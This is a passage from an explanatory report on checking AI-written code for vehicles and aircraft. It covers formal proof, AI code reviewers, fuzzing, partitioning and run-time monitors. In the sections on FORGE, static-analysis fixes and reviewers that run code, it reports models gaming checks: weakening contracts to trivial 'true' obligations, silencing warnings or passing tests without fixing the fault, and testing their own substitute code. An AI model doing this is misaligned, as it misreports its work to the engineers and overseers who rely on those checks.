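The truck maker Scania has tried deductive proof on production code much like the warning example. *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024) reports an early experiment with AI-written code, in which GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 wrote three modules from different mixtures of plain-language and formal specifications. The models had one try and received no feedback. Frama-C proved all 33 obligations for the fluid-level module that GPT-4-turbo wrote from the ACSL specification alone. It proved 5 of 23 when the model had only a general description in English, and 23 of 29 when the model had the ACSL plus plain-language descriptions.

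GPT-4-turbo wrote several programs that passed every obligation for a module that switches on backup power steering. A comparison tool could not show that five of them all behaved alike, so it sorted them into three groups. Patil and colleagues concluded that the specification allowed several interpretations, and they consider complete specifications rare in industry.

In 2026, Amilon and colleagues began with two modules that Scania's engineers had already written. One monitors the steering fluid. The other controls two valves in the gearbox of an electric vehicle and blocks them when shifting could make the motor spin too fast. The fluid module has 88 lines of C. Its formal specification is about three times as long: 127 lines of contracts for its two main functions, 109 for the functions it calls and 35 for its interface. On a laptop, Frama-C proved all 80 proof obligations for the fluid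 module in 8 seconds and all 86 for the gearbox module in 15.

A function could meet its contract and still call a function in another module that it shouldn't. The interface specification covers this case, which the other contracts do not address. The team therefore wrote a checker that, among other things, compares every outside call with a list of permitted calls.

The timer in the engineers' fluid module counts down when the level is not low, whereas the counter in the warning example drops to zero. If one reading in every 200 went missing, the example's lamp would never light. With the same readings missing, a counter that went down by one would light it after 3.02 seconds. An engineer could write a contract for either design and prove that the design meets it, so somebody still has to notice that one design is better.

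Amilon and colleagues then had two language models write the same modules. Each row describes one generated program:

| Model | Module | Lines of C | Proof of the contracts | MISRA C check | Interface check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gearbox | 93 | Proved | Passed | Passed |
| GPT-4o | Gearbox | 37 | Proved | Failed | Passed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Steering fluid | 179 | Timed out | Failed | Passed |
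| GPT-4o | Steering fluid | 83 | Timed out | Failed | Passed |

A timeout means that Frama-C did not finish within ten minutes. The code may still be correct, but a company could not use the result as evidence. The length of the code doesn't explain the timeouts, because GPT-4o's fluid module was slightly shorter than the engineers' own. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026, so newer models might well do better, especially if they are given the obligations that failed. Failing the MISRA check is also weak evidence against the code, because the engineers' gearbox module failed it too, probably because Scania uses its own version of the rules.

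### What costs the most

Specifying and proving each Scania module took one verification engineer about two weeks. That is roughly a ninth of a working day per line for the fluid module, compared with half a day per line for seL4. The solver found the proofs automatically, so nearly all of the two weeks went into writing the contracts. The written requirements for the fluid module were poor, so the team had to read the existing code to understand them. A team starting from scratch would have no trusted code to read, and if it consulted the AI-written code, it could easily copy a fault into the contract.

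This weakens one part of Kleppmann's argument. He expects the cost of verification to fall sharply because models will write the proofs, and he considers writing the specification far easier. That is plausible for a system like seL4, which needed 23 lines of proof for every line of code. At Scania the proofs already took almost no effort, so a model that wrote perfect proofs would have saved the engineer very little. To save more, it would also have to write good contracts, and someone would then have to check 271 lines of specification for 88 lines of C.

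The two weeks are easier to justify if the code changes often. Once the contracts exist, an engineer can prove a new version of the module in seconds, while human reviewers have to read the changes each time. Code models make rewriting easy, so this advantage should grow.

### Sending failed proofs back to the model

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system called FORGE, in which failed proofs guide the next attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in Java. FORGE translates the Java into mathematical models and runs three verifiers on them:

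- Dafny checks a contract for each change from one operating mode to another.
- FDR4 searches for deadlocks, in which the controller can do nothing more, and for endless internal loops.
- Isabelle proves that certain conditions hold in every state the controller can be in.

If verification fails, FORGE turns the verifier's message into an instruction about the Java code, such as adding a way out of a particular mode. The AI model edits the code and the cycle starts again. The developer never has to read the mathematical models.

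The team tried FORGE on a ground robot that avoids obstacles, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks. These systems had between 23 and 81 requirements, and their Java code was 221 to 618 lines long. The team ran FORGE five times on each, and all 15 runs passed every check within three rounds. None of 30 single attempts without feedback passed. In another experiment, the team withheld only the verifiers' reports, so the model still received feedback on compilation errors and badly structured code. All 15 runs ended with code that failed at least one verifier.

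The programs needed the verifiers' feedback to pass, but the 30 failures make the first drafts look more dangerous than they were. All ten programs for the gas robot failed to compile, which any coding agent would have fixed. All ten for the ground robot contained a name, `clock`, that clashed with a reserved word. In another case, Isabelle flagged a mode in which the gas robot had finished its work and had nothing left to do. Wei and colleagues describe this as harmless in the Java program, and the fix was to add a step that does nothing. Some rounds of feedback therefore made the code easier to verify without making it safer.

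The team also found that an early version of FORGE generated proof obligations containing only the word "true". A verifier accepts these for any program, so the proofs showed nothing about the code. The team replaced these obligations and added an audit for such cases. A code model could cause the same problem by weakening a contract to make a proof succeed, so the company has to keep the contract where the model cannot edit it.

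FORGE accepts only a restricted form of Java. Programs may not use several common features, such as unnamed functions, and each controller must follow a fixed pattern of nested `if` statements so that FORGE can recognise its operating modes. Nobody has proved that the translation from Java to the mathematical models is faithful, so the verifiers could approve a model that behaves differently from the program. Wei and colleagues therefore offer the results as something for an engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined". FORGE would also need a new translator for C, which most vehicle controllers run.

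### How often models succeed

The broadest measurement, *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025), is already more than a year old. It tested nine language models on thousands of formal specifications. For each one, the models had to write code and a proof that the code meets the specification, a task the paper calls vericoding. On most tasks, the models had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts.

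| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, a language designed for verification | 68% | 82% |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | 31% | 44% |
| Lean, a proof assistant | 18% | 27% |

Part of the gap between Dafny and Verus comes from machine arithmetic. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, while Verus requires the model to prove that numbers fit Rust's types. A Dafny version of the steering-fluid counter with an ordinary integer would reach 300 and pass verification, and someone could then introduce the 8-bit fault when rewriting the function in C. The lower figure, for Verus, is therefore closer to what embedded software needs.

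Models were improving quickly. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs that lacked only the annotations for the proof, the best single model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, and the models together solved 96%. But in roughly a quarter of the successful vericoding solutions that Bursuc and colleagues sampled, the model had proved something other than what the task intended. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a person or, more often, a model had translated badly. The vericoding tasks were also small, typically needing fewer than 100 lines. Wei and colleagues cite another Dafny test from 2025 in which success fell by 92% when a proof had to connect several functions.

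Reported results for C are better. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write C code and ACSL contracts from plain-language requirements. Its system keeps a set of candidate programs, combines ideas from the better ones and stops when Frama-C proves that one meets its contract. It succeeded on about 90% of tasks. When the description covered only what the code should do, it succeeded on 88%, compared with 65% for an earlier method. However, the same system writes the contract and the code, so a successful proof shows only that the two agree. Given the original requirement for the warning lamp, a model could easily write a contract that resets the counter when a reading is missing, and Frama-C could then prove that the code does so.

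In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate each requirement for nine Lockheed Martin aerospace control programs into a statement in C. ESBMC then checked the unmodified programs against these statements. The combination reached the right verdict in 46.5% of cases. This was about as good as a NASA toolchain that requires more manual work, and the combination raised fewer false alarms than the toolchain did. The model sometimes misread a requirement, so Wang and colleagues still want people to monitor the results.

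### Proofs by the million lines

The newest projects are far larger. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, and found faults that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

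Google DeepMind had a similar result in November. Its system AlphaProof Code verified key security properties of the messaging app Signal in four weeks. According to AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026), the agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, while people wrote 26,000 lines. Nobody will read that much proof, so trust in the result depends on the checker and on the part that people wrote. AI Founders adds that agents must not be able to edit the checker.

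Anthropic and Google sell the models involved, so they have a commercial interest in these results, but the results counter the old objection that proof is too expensive for real software. Both projects also worked on compiled code, so their proofs do not depend on the correctness of the compiler, which is a large part of what would otherwise have to be trusted.

The properties were narrower than a safety engineer would want, because a secure program can still do the wrong thing. The warning function with the 8-bit counter never reads or writes outside its own memory, so it would pass a proof of memory safety but still leave the driver without a warning. Proving that the lamp lights in time requires someone to write a contract about the lamp, and writing contracts was the laborious part at Scania.

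Tools for languages used in safety-critical work are developing along the same lines. AdaCore's GNAT Foundry covers SPARK. Barker (2026) reported in November, in *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust*, that AdaCore and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University will work together on Verus proofs for Rust software that must be highly reliable. Both announcements come from a company with products to sell, and neither gives a success rate that can be compared with the figures for Dafny.

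### Proof in certified aircraft software

Aircraft makers used proof long before language models could write code. For the A380, Airbus replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs using Caveat, a deductive prover. It also used Astrée, an abstract interpreter, to show that flight control software could not fail through errors such as overflow or division by zero. Companies can now officially claim credit for such work under DO-333.

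Kleppmann notes that formal methods remain uncommon even among engineers who build aircraft and medical devices. Amilon and colleagues consider proof assistants far removed from everyday engineering, which is one reason they chose a more automatic tool. There appears to be no public example of certified aircraft software in which a code model wrote both the code and its proof.

The existing rules would probably allow a proof to replace code review. If a company drops the review because a prover has verified the code, it has to qualify the prover, not the model that wrote the code. Because a prover only checks code, it would need no more than TQL-4, even at Level A. Its supplier can also describe exactly what it is supposed to do. The company would still have to test the software on the real hardware, and people would still have to review the contracts.

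## The case for checking AI code with AI

A proof covers only what someone has written in a contract, and people already approve many AI-written changes without comment because there are too many to read. Some engineers therefore want AI to check the code too. They argue that code models will keep producing more code with subtler faults, so only a checker that improves at the same pace can keep up. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) write in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that language models and the critics built from them will keep getting more intelligent, while human intelligence will not.

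The volume of AI-written code is a good reason to check it with AI. Four people would need 400 person-hours to inspect 10,000 lines, which a model can read in minutes. How the model checks the code determines whether it finds the subtle faults and how many false alarms it raises.

### A model that reviews a change

An AI reviewer receives the lines that a change adds and removes, usually with the surrounding files, the project's rules and the requirement. It can open other files to see how they use the changed function. It then comments on particular lines. Sashiko, an open-source system, reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, the C code at the core of the Linux operating system. It examines each change from several angles, such as overall design, security, memory use and the timing of parallel tasks.

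In the repaired steering-fluid function, a missing reading takes the `else` branch and resets the counter, so a loose connector can suppress the warning indefinitely. A model could usefully point this out even though no requirement mentions missing readings.

The comments can also be wrong. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight expert developers judged AI reviews of ten pieces of the company's code and complained of wrong variable types, irrelevant or incorrect remarks, and wordiness. Other comments flag deliberate choices, such as leaving out a pointer check that the calling function has already made. If the model writes no comment, nobody can tell whether it checked for the loose connector and found no problem or didn't check for it.

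### A model that writes tests and fuzzing harnesses

Instead of commenting, a model can write a program that exposes the fault. It receives the requirement and the function's interface, and returns a test such as this one:

```c
void test_lamp_on_after_3_seconds(void)
{
    for (int i = 0; i < 300; i++) {
        set_fake_sensor(LOW);        /* stands in for the real sensor */
        fluid_warning_step();
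    }
    assert(warning_is_on());
}
```

With the 8-bit counter, this test fails every time, on any computer.

A test checks one case that its author thought of. A fuzzer generates millions of inputs, keeps those that reach new parts of the code and varies them to make more. It produces only raw bytes, so it needs a harness, a small program that turns the bytes into calls to the function being tested and checks the result. Writing harnesses is tedious, so it is a good task to give a model.

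The harness's design strongly affects whether the fuzzer finds a bug. Suppose each byte stands for one sensor reading, and the harness checks that the lamp is on after 300 LOW readings with no OK reading among them. Random bytes would practically never produce 300 readings without an OK, so the fuzzer could run for years without finding anything. If each pair of bytes instead stands for a reading and the number of cycles it lasts, the fuzzer will soon try 199 cycles of LOW, one missing reading and 199 more cycles of LOW. The lamp stays off during this sequence, so the check fails.

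That check is based on the assumption that a missing reading should not restart the count. If a model wrote a harness based on the opposite assumption, the faulty function would pass. Harnesses can also raise false alarms by calling a function in ways the real software never does, for example with a counter that starts at 5,000.

### A model that fixes static-analysis warnings

Static analysers produce long lists of warnings, and a model can work through them. It receives each warning with the rule behind it and the surrounding code, and proposes a change. The pipeline then compiles the code and reruns the analyser and the tests, and an engineer accepts or rejects the result. Kirchner and Knoll used a similar loop for their cruise control, in which the analyser cppcheck checked the code against rules such as MISRA's.

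A model can easily make a compiler warning disappear without fixing the fault. When a compiler reports that an 8-bit number is always less than 300, the right fix is a larger type. But the model could instead replace 300 with 255 throughout. The compiler warning would disappear, but the lamp would come on after 2.55 seconds. The test above would still pass because the lamp is on at 3 seconds, and the requirement as worded doesn't forbid lighting it early. Drivers would see more false warnings in long bends.

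In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found this kind of error in harder repairs. They had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 fix six serious security flaws under varying instructions, and few of the fixes succeeded. The models often blocked only some of the ways to reach the flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Some fixes changed what the program did in normal use. A typical analyser warning is much simpler than these flaws, so models should do better on it, but an engineer still has to check whether the fix corrects the fault or only silences the warning.

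### An opinion and a failing test

A failing test written by an AI model requires much less trust in the model than a review comment does. A comment is an opinion that somebody has to investigate before acting on. Anyone can rerun the test to confirm that it fails, and then only has to decide whether the expected result is correct. The test also remains valid when the supplier replaces the model, and the team can keep it to catch the same fault later.

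In *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters to the people who receive the reports. They took 100 recent Sashiko reviews that reported problems in kernel changes. For each review, their system, ReproCue, tried to write a program that triggers the reported failure. One agent writes the program, and another builds a kernel with the right options and boots it in a virtual machine. The agents revise the program and the kernel build until the kernel crashes as the review describes or the budget runs out. An attempt took 73 minutes and cost 21 cents on average.

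ReproCue succeeded for 49 of the 100 reviews. A conventional fuzzer aimed at the suspicious code succeeded for 9, with 24 hours for each review. Wu and colleagues sent the 49 programs to the kernel's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go in, who replied to 35 and confirmed 34 of the faults, or 69% of those sent. Maintainers replied to 21% of a sample of Sashiko's ordinary text reviews and confirmed 9%.

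Part of that gap exists because ReproCue had already filtered out the reports it could not reproduce, including any that were wrong. But the project was short of maintainers' time, and the filtering took none of it.

The other 51 reviews may still have identified real faults. When Wu and colleagues tried ReproCue on 100 known faults, it reproduced only 64. A company that rejected every AI report without a failing test would therefore miss many real faults. ReproCue detects a fault by the crash it causes, but the steering-fluid function never crashes, so a test for it has to specify when the lamp should be on.

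Letting a reviewer run code does not guarantee useful evidence either. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) let a coding agent run code while it judged 300 short programs. The agent used commands on 171 of them, but in 168 of those cases it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. Such a run may show that the correction works, but not that the original was faulty.

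### From CriticGPT to current reviewers

CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained to criticise code, was an early sign that models could beat people at checking it. The team paid contractors to insert subtle faults into code that ChatGPT had written, and to check that an existing critic missed each fault in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then compared and rated AI-written comments on the altered code, and the ratings guided the new critic's training.

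CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted faults than experienced contractors did, though the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each example. It also reported more faults that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with its comments found about as many faults as CriticGPT did alone and made fewer false claims than it did. Tuning CriticGPT to list more problems made it catch more real faults but also raise more false alarms. The code was mostly short Python, which is very different from the software in a vehicle controller.

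The best figure for C code comes from Sashiko's developer. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, tested the system on 1,000 recent kernel faults that developers had later found and fixed. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it detected 53%, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, so the result suggests that an AI review after the human one could catch about half of the faults that would otherwise escape and later come to light. The set leaves out every fault that human reviewers caught, so it can't show whether Sashiko is a better reviewer than they are. It also leaves out faults that nobody has discovered yet, which may be harder to detect.

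Gushchin says false alarms are much harder to measure, and that Sashiko is rarely "dead wrong" but can raise trivial points. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko mandatory for changes to the kernel's memory management, and cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes, one of the less happy maintainers, objected that this was the share of reviews that found at least one real fault. A review can contain several comments, so the share of correct comments is lower.

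Farrag measured both kinds of error in six current models reviewing short Python and Java programs. When the models gave only a verdict, they accepted 1% of the faulty programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain the fault and fix it, they accepted 0.8% and rejected 5.9%. When a model rightly rejected a program, its fix passed the tests 93% of the time, but when it wrongly rejected one, 29% of its fixes broke the program or would not run.

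These false-alarm rates would have been much higher if Farrag had trusted the test set's labels. Under the original labels, corrected only with stronger tests, the models rejected 16% of the programs labeled correct when they had to explain and fix. Farrag then checked the rejections and found that many were justified. In all, 79 programs labeled correct failed on valid inputs, some because a number overflowed. One round of checks uncovered 39 faults, and a model had already named 29 of them. Many supposed false alarms are thus real faults that people have overlooked, so a company that measures its AI reviewer against old review records will underrate it.

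Stronger models also raised fewer false alarms. Under the same labels used for the 16% figure, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of the correct programs, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. This supports the claim that AI checkers improve along with the models that write the code. But all these programs were small and self-contained, so a 1% miss rate on them is weak evidence that a checker would catch faults that depend on a truck's wiring.

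### How many alarms per real fault

Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of extra reviewing when faults are rare. Suppose an AI reviewer checks 1,000 functions, of which 2% are faulty. It flags 90% of the faulty functions (18 of 20) and 10% of the correct ones (98 of 980). Somebody then has to read 116 alarms to find 18 faults, or about 6.4 alarms per fault.

If the code model improves until only 0.2% of functions are faulty, the same reviewer becomes far more tiresome:

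| Faulty functions | False-alarm rate | Faults flagged per 1,000 functions | False alarms | Alarms read per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 6.4 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 1.8 | 99.8 | 56 |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1.8 | 10 | 6.5 |

As faults become rarer, false alarms have to become rarer at the same rate, or engineers will spend more time reviewing alarms for each real fault they find. An engineer who has read 40 false alarms in a row will probably give the next alarm little thought, even if it reports a real fault, such as one involving a loose connector.

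With Farrag's figures for reviews that include a fix, a 2% fault rate would mean 3.9 alarms per fault. That is bearable, especially since the alternative is to read everything. In the first row of the table, the engineer reads 116 functions instead of 1,000, and about one in six is faulty instead of one in 50. People search better when targets are more common, so the AI reviewer may also make the engineer more attentive. However, it misses two faulty functions among the 884 it does not flag. If the company stops reading unflagged functions, nobody will find those two before testing, and the rules on tool qualification require evidence that the company can trust the reviewer when it flags nothing.

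A failing test helps because a computer can discard many false alarms before a person sees them. Repeating the review also removes some. When Farrag's six models judged a correct program twice, they reversed 28 of their 167 initial rejections.

### What developers do with the comments

Companies usually report the share of AI comments that developers "resolved", which is easy to measure. At the appliance maker Beko, that share was 73.8%, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026). The paper warns that closing a comment thread does not prove that anyone repaired the fault. *How do AI code reviews impact engineering teams?*, a summary of the deployment, reports that developers dismissed the other 26.2%. The average time to finish a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, and human reviewers wrote almost as many comments as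 before. For a safety team, a slower process could be worthwhile if it finds more faults, but it would not relieve the shortage of reviewers.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments by AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. Developers resolved or acted on 71% of the comments that the researchers could label. When developers discussed the rest, their most common reasons for leaving them unresolved were that the suggestion was wrong or that they had chosen the design on purpose. Only about 7% of the unresolved comments received any reply, so most may have been either false alarms or real faults that nobody looked into. Developers were most likely to act on a comment if it included a code suggestion.

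Programmers are choosier about complete fixes. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a system at Meta that writes a patch whenever a reviewer's comment calls for a change. When the system used GPT-4o, programmers accepted 21% of the patches they saw. GPT-4o is now two years old, and programmers can reject a sound patch over taste.

### Faults that people missed for decades

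AI systems have reportedly found faults in C code that experts had studied for years. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced twelve new vulnerabilities on 27 January 2026. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* states that the company's AI system found all twelve. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

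An example closer to embedded software is a flaw in EDK II, the open-source basis of most server firmware, which runs before the operating system starts. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports that an internal research model found the flaw and that fixing it on machines already in use could take months. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, adds that maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. Google's AI found the same flaw independently.

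These companies sell AI models or AI security services and choose which successes to announce. Results on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are more modest. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post by curl's lead developer, stresses that the Mythos model found only one vulnerability. Earlier AI tools had already led to many fixes in curl, and new faults were getting harder to find.

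People also struggle to keep up with the findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 91% of them, or about 1.1 alarms per real fault, though those 1,900 may not be typical. Only 97 fixes had been applied. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. A carmaker that ran such a model on the code in its existing controllers would need engineers to check and fix what it found.

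Most of these are security faults, often memory errors. The flickering sensor is a logic fault, in which the program doesn't crash but breaks a rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find such faults, and the simplest worked best. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, identifies the two most successful as plain code review and informal correctness proofs. In an informal proof, the model argues in ordinary language that the program is correct, and any step it cannot justify points to a possible fault. The Anthropic study found more than 100 flaws in the part of the Linux kernel that decides whether small add-on programs are safe to run.

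An informal proof could work well on the steering-fluid function. The model would try to argue that 3 seconds of low fluid always bring the counter to 300, because every call adds one. That argument fails when a reading is missing. The rules that code must obey are fairly well known for the kernel and the Rust compiler, but for this function the model would have to work out for itself that the driver needs the warning even when a connector is loose.

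There is much less evidence from vehicle software. In the trials by Kirchner and Knoll and by Nouri and colleagues, AI wrote the driving code, and conventional tools or people checked it. A carmaker could learn more by repeating Gushchin's test on its own C code, giving an AI reviewer the old changes that introduced faults and counting how many it flags.

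## The case for limiting what generated code can do

People, proofs and AI reviewers all miss some faults. A fourth group of engineers would therefore spend less effort on finding every last fault and more on limiting the harm that the remaining ones can do. A household fuse works this way, protecting the wiring whichever appliance goes wrong. Software engineers were using several such measures long before code models existed.

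### A diagram from the model, code from a generator

One measure is to have the code model draft a design instead of writing C. The design is a diagram of blocks and connections with an exact meaning, which a qualified code generator such as Ansys's SCADE translates into C. SCADE's diagrams also have a text form, which suits a language model. For example, the line `y = init -> K1*u - K2*pre(y)` describes a simple filter. Its output y starts at `init`, and in each later cycle it is K1 times the input u minus K2 times the previous y.

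The generator always turns the same diagram into the same code, so its supplier can list every translation it performs and test each one. Taft, Richa and Toom's *Building Trust in a Model-Based Automatic Code Generator* gives the example of a "gain" block, which multiplies a signal by a constant. Whenever a test diagram contains one, the generator checks that its output multiplies the right signal by the right constant. There are more than a hundred kinds of block, most with several variants. In 2016 Taft, Richa and Toom estimated that verifying a 100,000-line generator to the top qualification level in the traditional way would cost about $5 million. SCADE's was then the only commercial generator to have reached that level.

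Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023), a handbook for customers, explains which work this saves. The diagram serves as the low-level requirements, and the generator's qualification meets six objectives that concern the source code:

| Question | C written by a code model | C from the qualified generator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the C match the low-level requirements and the architecture? | Engineers review it | Qualification answers this |
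| Does it follow the coding standard, and can engineers trace it to requirements? | Engineers or tools check it | Qualification answers this |
| Do the low-level requirements meet the high-level ones? | Engineers review them | Engineers review and simulate the diagram |
| Do the tests achieve MC/DC? | The team measures it on the code | Full coverage of the diagram is enough, under certain conditions |
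| Does the program fit the available time and memory? | The team analyses and measures it | The same |
| Does it work on the real computer? | The team tests it | The same |

Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C* makes clear that the saving depends on nobody editing the generated C. Ansys (2024), which sells the tools, estimates that a newer workflow that also generates the low-level tests saves 30%. AdaCore, which also works on code generators, likewise says that engineers need not review and test the source code separately but still have to verify the design and the finished application. For cars, Ansys supplies qualification evidence up to TCL3.

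The Ansys handbook includes a block similar to the steering-fluid counter, called a Confirmator. It passes on a signal only after the signal has been true for a set number of cycles, and the handbook recommends it as protection against unreliable inputs. The generated C stores the count as a 32-bit number, which can hold 300, but the count restarts whenever the signal is false. If the code model connects the block to a signal that is true only for LOW readings, it recreates the flickering-sensor fault, and the generator would reproduce that fault exactly in C.

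Measuring coverage on the diagram can reveal a gap in the requirements. In another of the handbook's examples, no test had reset one block, because the requirement that a mode change should reset it was missing. The team then completed the requirements. Measuring coverage this way wouldn't work for the Confirmator, because any test with an OK reading exercises the reset.

It is also unclear how well language models can draw such diagrams. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agent systems on 101 tasks in Simulink, another tool for designing with block diagrams. The best system scored only 42.86 overall. Some agents produced no usable diagram, and others produced one that missed the engineering requirements. Even some high-scoring diagrams were badly laid out, which matters if people have to review them. No comparable test appears to exist for SCADE.

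A lack of training data may be part of the reason. The FORGE team considered having its model write in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, but chose Java. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) puts the number of public RoboChart files in the low hundreds, compared with hundreds of millions for Java. The team also wanted to avoid qualifying a RoboChart generator, an obstacle that SCADE's users don't face.

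### Keeping the code in its own compartment

A second measure is to isolate the code, so that its faults can't spread to other programs on the same computer. Aircraft operating systems that follow the ARINC 653 standard do this by partitioning, which gives each program its own area of memory and a fixed slot in a repeating schedule. Suppose a 50-millisecond cycle gives 20 milliseconds to flight control, 10 to the hydraulic warning and 20 to a maintenance logger that a code model wrote. If the logger gets stuck in an endless loop, the operating system stops it when its 20 milliseconds are up, and flight control starts on time. If the logger tries to write to another program's memory, the hardware blocks the attempt.

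Partitioning lets the team develop the log to Level D and flight control to Level A on one computer. Without it, the log would have to meet Level A too, because a fault in the log could make flight control fail. The partitioning itself has to meet Level A.

ISO 26262 calls the corresponding property freedom from interference. Under the definition Flaherty cites in *How AI impacts the qualification of safety-critical automotive software*, no failure in one part may cause another part to fail in a way that violates a safety requirement. Engineers have to consider the data that parts exchange as well as memory and timing, because a late or corrupted message can also do harm. In the same article, Mark Pitchford of LDRA, which sells testing tools, recommends putting learned components in separate compartments and checking the range of their output. The same precautions would work for AI-written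 C.

Isolation protects the other programs, but it doesn't make the isolated one correct. A warning function with the 8-bit counter would still fail in its own compartment.

### Splitting a safety requirement

ASIL decomposition goes further, because it can reduce the work on the AI-written part of a safety function. Designers give the same safety requirement to two independent parts, each able to meet it alone, and may then develop one or both to a lower grade. These are the permitted splits for the two strictest grades, where QM stands for ordinary quality management:

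| Original grade | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the grades in each split add up to the original grade.

For example, the requirement that the steering motor must not turn the wheels by itself is rated ASIL D. A company could let a code model write the full steering-assistance function under QM. The company would also develop a short ASIL D program that cuts power to the motor when its force doesn't fit what the driver is doing. Most of the safety work would then go into that program's few hundred lines, but the company would still have to integrate and test the two parts together as ASIL D software.

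The parts must also be independent, so the company has to look for anything that could make both fail at once, such as a shared sensor, power supply or processor. If the same code model wrote both parts from the same ambiguous requirement, they may well contain the same fault, and splitting them would not protect against it.

### A monitor that can take over

The short program that cuts the motor is an example of a run-time monitor. The best-known general design, the Simplex architecture, has a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple verified controller as a fallback, and a monitor that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The fallback only has to keep the machine safe, not do everything the complex controller does. Researchers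 now use Simplex mostly for neural networks, but it can limit what AI-written C can do in the same way.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback early enough for the fallback to prevent a violation. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from that state onward. A common technique is to switch before the edge of the recoverable states, by a margin equal to the system's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

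As an invented example, a code model has written the autopilot of a small cargo aircraft, which must never bank more than 60°. The aircraft can roll at up to 20° per second. The monitor reads the bank angle every 0.05 seconds, and the fallback levels the wings. In the worst case, the autopilot starts rolling at full speed and passes the switching angle just after a check:

| Stage | Time | Further roll |
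|---|---|---|
| Until the next check | 0.05 s | 1° |
| Until the control surfaces respond to the fallback | 0.25 s | 5° |
| Until the roll stops, slowing by 40° per second every second | 0.50 s | 5° |
| Total | 0.80 s | 11° |

The monitor therefore has to switch at 49°. At that point the aircraft is 0.55 seconds from the limit if nobody intervenes, which is probably too little time for a pilot to notice the problem and react. Switching at 49° leaves no margin, so if the control surfaces took 0.35 seconds to respond instead of 0.25, the aircraft would pass the limit and reach 62°.

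This monitor measures only the angle, so it must always allow for the fastest roll. It would end even a steady, harmless turn at 52°. The monitor in the 2022 study is less cautious. While the vehicle is moving, it calculates every position the vehicle could reach in the next moments and switches controllers only if one of them involves a collision. This gives the main controller more freedom but makes the monitor more complicated and harder to verify.

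Engineers also have to decide when the autopilot gets control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor may switch back once the system is safe and stable. That is reasonable if a gust of wind caused the problem, but after a software fault the same inputs will produce the same failure, so it may be better to leave the fallback in control until landing.

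### What the monitor itself has to meet

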